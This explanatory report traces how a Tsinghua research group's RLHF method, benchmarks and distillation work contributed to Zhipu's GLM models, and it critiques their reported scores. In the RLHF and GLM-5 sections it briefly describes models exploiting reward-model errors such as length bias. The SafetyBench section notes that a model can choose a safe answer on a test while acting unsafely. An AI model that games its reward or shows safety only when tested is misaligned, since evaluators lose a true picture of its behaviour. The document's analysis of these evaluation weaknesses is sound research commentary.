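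The strongest evidence that CoAI's research contributed to a GLM model is the use of a CoAI method in its training, because training determines how a model behaves. A score on a CoAI test shows that Zhipu used the group's work to measure a finished model. A CoAI member's name on a report shows that the person was involved, but not what they did.

| Model | CoAI members named | Tests with CoAI authors | Training methods with CoAI authors |
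|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM, 6B and 32B | Huang, Wang | AlignBench | RLHF method |
| GLM-4 | Huang, Wang, Jiale Cheng | AlignBench, SafetyBench | The same RLHF method |
| GLM-4.5 | Huang and Wang (advisors), Bosi Wen, Zhuoer Feng | SafetyBench | None cited |
| GLM-5 | Huang and Wang (advisors), Bosi Wen, Zhuoer Feng | None | One of four sources cited for the final stage |

### Training ChatGLM on human preferences

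*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu et al., 2024) describes the whole process, from collecting preferences to training the chat model. Seven of the 11 authors list a Zhipu affiliation, and the other four, Huang, Wang, Jie Tang and Yuxiao Dong, list only Tsinghua. The paper notes that its first two authors contributed equally but does not describe each author's role, so Huang and Wang may have designed part of the method or only advised on it.

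The team first collected prompts that resembled real use and filtered out unclear or unanswerable ones, such as a request for tomorrow's winning lottery number. Annotators then compared pairs of responses for both helpfulness and safety but gave a single overall verdict, so the reward model learned no separate score for safety. The team trained the reward model on 221,866 of these comparisons.

People tend to prefer longer responses, and a reward model can learn to favour length instead of quality. Hou and colleagues grouped the response pairs by difference in length, then balanced each group so that annotators had preferred the longer response as often as the shorter one. Length would then no longer help the reward model predict which response annotators had preferred.

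When the team went on to train ChatGLM with the reward model, raw scores were a poor guide because they varied widely between tasks. A mediocre story might score higher than a good solution to a maths problem. The team therefore generated one response to each prompt in advance and measured new responses against it:

reward = score of new response − score of reference response − β × drift

If the reference story scores 3.0 and the new one scores 3.5, the difference is 0.5. The difference is the same for a maths solution that scores −0.5 against a reference score of −1.0. The reference is an ordinary model response, unlike the checked reference answers in AlignBench.

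Drift is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to write the response than the original model was. The setting β determines how heavily drift counts against the reward. Without this penalty, training could move the model far from its earlier behaviour, towards responses that the reward model overrates.

Even with the penalty, the model lost some skills during RLHF. It sometimes called itself "an AI assistant" instead of ChatGLM, and it made mistakes in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. To preserve these skills, the team mixed a small number of human-written examples into RLHF and trained the model to predict their text, as in supervised fine-tuning.

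### Where people noticed the improvement

With GPT-4 as the judge, the 32-billion-parameter model's AlignBench score rose from 6.37 to 6.75. The 6-billion-parameter model went from 4.58 to 4.90.

Hou and colleagues also asked people to compare the larger model's responses to 400 Chinese requests before and after RLHF. The raters preferred the version after RLHF in 30% of cases and the version before it in 15%, and called the rest ties. A split of about 120 to 60 would be very unlikely if the two versions were equally good.

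The two tests used different questions, but several of their categories are similar:

| Type of request | AlignBench before RLHF | AlignBench after RLHF | People preferred the new model | People preferred the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 7.45 | 7.92 | 40% | 8% |
| Role play | 7.38 | 7.96 | 42% | 16% |
| Knowledge | 7.47 | 7.27 | 36% | 14% |
| Logic | 5.42 | 6.02 | 20% | 16% |
| Mathematics | 5.87 | 5.85 | 16% | 14% |

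Both tests show clear gains in writing and role play and almost none in mathematics. In logic, AlignBench shows a large gain, but human graders saw little difference. Logic makes up a quarter of the overall AlignBench score, so its rise of 0.60 accounts for 0.15 of the total gain of 0.38, or about 40%. However, the human test had only 50 requests of each type, so it could have missed a modest gain in logic.

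Longer responses may explain part of the improvement. The 32B model's average response grew from 306 to 380 tokens despite the correction for length. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to reward longer responses and that this may have raised the scores for creative writing. The human graders may have had the same preference.

The smaller model complicates this explanation. According to the paper's table, its responses shortened from 255 to 237 tokens after RLHF, while its AlignBench score rose by 0.32. That would be good evidence of a gain unrelated to length. But according to the paper's text, all the trained models wrote longer responses than before, so either the text or the table is wrong.

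Hou and colleagues do not compare reward models trained with and without the length correction, so the correction's effect is unknown. In a separate test, the larger reward model's preferences matched people's on 65% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model this weak can still be useful in training because random errors largely cancel out, but consistent errors are more dangerous because the chat model can learn to exploit them.

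Zhipu used models trained with this method to run its public ChatGLM website and mobile apps, so work that Huang and Wang co-wrote reached ordinary users.

### GLM-4: the same method, and a tie with GPT-4 Turbo

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) cite this RLHF work in *ChatGLM* as part of the training of GLM-4, Zhipu's main model that year. They credit supervised fine-tuning with most of the alignment. RLHF helped with remaining problems, including unsafe responses, unwanted refusals and mixtures of Chinese and English. The method that CoAI researchers helped develop therefore contributed to GLM-4's training, but was probably not the largest part of it.

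Huang, Wang and Jiale Cheng are among the paper's 57 authors, who are listed alphabetically by first name without their roles. Cheng was one of the CoAI students who had interned at Zhipu.

Zeng and colleagues tested GLM-4 on a corrected version of AlignBench. They write that it did better than GPT-4 Turbo and had the highest overall score, but in their table both GLM-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo score 8.00. Recalculating the totals from the category scores gives GLM-4 a lead of 0.0025 points, which is smaller than the rounding error. Elsewhere they say, more accurately, that GLM-4 "matches" GPT-4 Turbo.

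A tie was still a good result for Zhipu. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher in mathematics (8.32 to 7.89), and GLM-4 scored higher in logic (7.95 to 7.67). The scores could have been biased toward either model, since the judge was again a GPT-4 model and some of the questions came from ChatGLM's users. All of the questions had also been public for months.

### SafetyBench: choosing a safe answer

AlignBench leaves out safety, so Zhipu tested that with SafetyBench, which also has CoAI authors. SafetyBench has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English on seven subjects, from physical health to unfairness and bias. Huang and Tang both co-wrote it, so it was not independent of Zhipu either.

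A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. The GLM-4.5 results come from the technical report *GLM-4.5* (2025), by a team from Zhipu and Tsinghua:

| Subject | GLM-4 | GPT-4 | GLM-4.5 | Kimi K2 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and morality | 92.3 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 93.0 | 92.0 |
| Illegal activities | 91.3 | 93.3 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 94.3 |
| Mental health | 93.3 | 93.0 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
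| Offensiveness | 86.3 | 87.7 | 83.0 | 90.3 | 85.3 |
| Physical health | 92.3 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 97.3 | 95.7 |
| Privacy and property | 88.6 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 91.3 |
| Unfairness and bias | 66.0 | 73.3 | 77.4 | 71.3 | 74.0 |
| Overall | 87.2 | 89.7 | 89.9 | 90.5 | 89.7 |

GLM-4 scored 2.5 points below GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues point out its weakness in physical health, but the gap in unfairness and bias was larger, at 7.3 points.

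GLM-4.5 scored 89.87, between Kimi K2 at 90.48 and GPT-4.1 at 89.71. Its weak point was offensiveness, where it came second to last among the seven models tested. The report discusses the results for the other six subjects but not for offensiveness.

The differences between these three models are too small to rank them. The *GLM-4.5* report gives the full total of 11,435 questions, but the test appears to have used far fewer. Of the 49 subject scores in the report's table, 48 are multiples of a third of a point, as they would be with 300 questions per subject. With the resulting total of 2,100 questions, an overall score near 90% would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than GLM-4.5's 0.16-point lead over GPT-4.1.

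The GLM-4 team says it used a reduced Chinese set without the most sensitive questions. Some companies' services block these questions, which would have made the comparison unfair. But leaving them out removes many of the cases in which a model's safety matters most.

A larger problem is that a model can recognise a safe answer without behaving safely. For example, in a multiple-choice question about a stranger who wants a neighbour's home address, a model may pick the option to refuse, but still help a user who asks it to find the address. In a real conversation, the model has no list of options to choose from, and the user may disguise the request, invent a good reason or keep asking after a refusal.

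Some questions also test knowledge more than restraint. The section on illegal activities covers basic knowledge of the law, and Zeng and colleagues say the physical health section requires common sense about the physical world. A model could score higher on both sections by learning more facts, without becoming less willing to help someone cause harm.

SafetyBench is therefore a reasonable check for gaps in a model's understanding of safety, but a high score is weak evidence that the model is safe to use. The GLM-4 team also had a red team, which tried to provoke harmful responses. People rewrote these responses, and the GLM-4 team used the corrected versions in further training. Red-teaming is closer to a test of behaviour, but the paper does not report how often the attacks succeeded before or after this training.

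### Advisors and students on the newer models

The *GLM-4.5* report lists Huang and Wang among its eight advisors, and *GLM-5* (2026), the report on the next generation, lists them among its six. Neither report explains what an advisor does.

The contributor lists for both models include Bosi Wen and Zhuoer Feng from Huang's group, who co-wrote AlignBench and CritiqueLLM. This suggests that they continued to bring experience from CoAI's evaluation research to Zhipu, even where the reports cite none of the group's papers.

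The GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 reports describe training methods that resemble CoAI's work on automatic judges, but neither cites CritiqueLLM. GLM-4.5 learned to follow instructions with rewards from fixed rules, a reward model and "a critique model". GLM-5's rewards came partly from language models that evaluate responses, because the team found them harder to exploit than ordinary reward models. Model judges were common across the industry by then, so the resemblance alone does not show that Zhipu used CoAI's judge.

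GLM-5's role-play training is similar. The team collected conversations in several languages and filtered them for qualities such as creativity and consistency over long dialogues. CoAI had studied the same problems in CharacterGLM, but the GLM-5 report does not cite it.

The strongest evidence for a CoAI method in GLM-5 comes from the last stage of training. GLM-5 went through several rounds of reinforcement learning, and each round could damage skills learned in earlier ones. To recover those skills, the team used distillation, in which one model learns from another. The teachers were versions of GLM-5 saved at earlier stages.

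The current model writes a response, and a teacher calculates the probability it would have given each token. The training signal for a token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the current model's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 50% and the current model gives it 25%, the signal is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes that token more likely. If the teacher's probability is lower than the current model's, the signal is negative and training makes the token less likely.

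The team cites four sources for this method. One is *MiniLLM*, a distillation paper by Gu, Dong, Wei and Huang, and the other three come from Alibaba's Qwen team, Xiaomi and the American company Thinking Machines Lab. Huang's research is therefore part of the background to GLM-5's training, but the citation does not show that Zhipu needed CoAI to develop this stage.

### Zhipu's move to other tests

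AlignBench does not appear in the GLM-4.5 results. To test general conversation, the team instead had one evaluator score the models' responses, in random order, to 660 real user prompts. GLM-4.5 averaged 8.37 out of 10 on the Chinese prompts, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 8.05 and Kimi K2 at 7.03. Human grading avoids the biases of a model judge, but the result depends on one person's taste, and only 108 of the prompts were in Chinese.

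CritiqueLLM is also missing from the reports. When they name the model that graded a test, it comes from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that openly available grading models could introduce "systematic bias" on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web. The team chose OpenAI's o3-mini because its verdicts agreed best with human ones.

The *GLM-5* report contains no SafetyBench score and no other test of whether the model avoids harm. The annotators who compared responses for ChatGLM in 2024 and those who did so for GLM-4.5 considered safety. The stated aims of GLM-5's general training were correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks. Zhipu may have done unpublished safety work, but an outside reader has less to check than with GLM-4 or GLM-4.5.

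This matters more as the models become better at hacking. Zhipu's model card for GLM-5.3, a 2026 successor, states that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks within two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. The card reports three measures of hacking ability but not how often the model refuses to help an attacker.

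Zhipu delayed releasing the model's weights, the files needed to run it, because of the model's hacking ability, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anyone can now download the weights, and Zhipu can no longer control how people use them. SafetyBench would be little help in judging the hacking risk, because multiple-choice questions cannot show what a model will do when a user gives it hacking tools and a target.

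The GLM-5.3 model card asks researchers to cite the GLM-5 report, so Huang's and Wang's names appear in the citation there too. This does not show that either of them worked on GLM-5.3.
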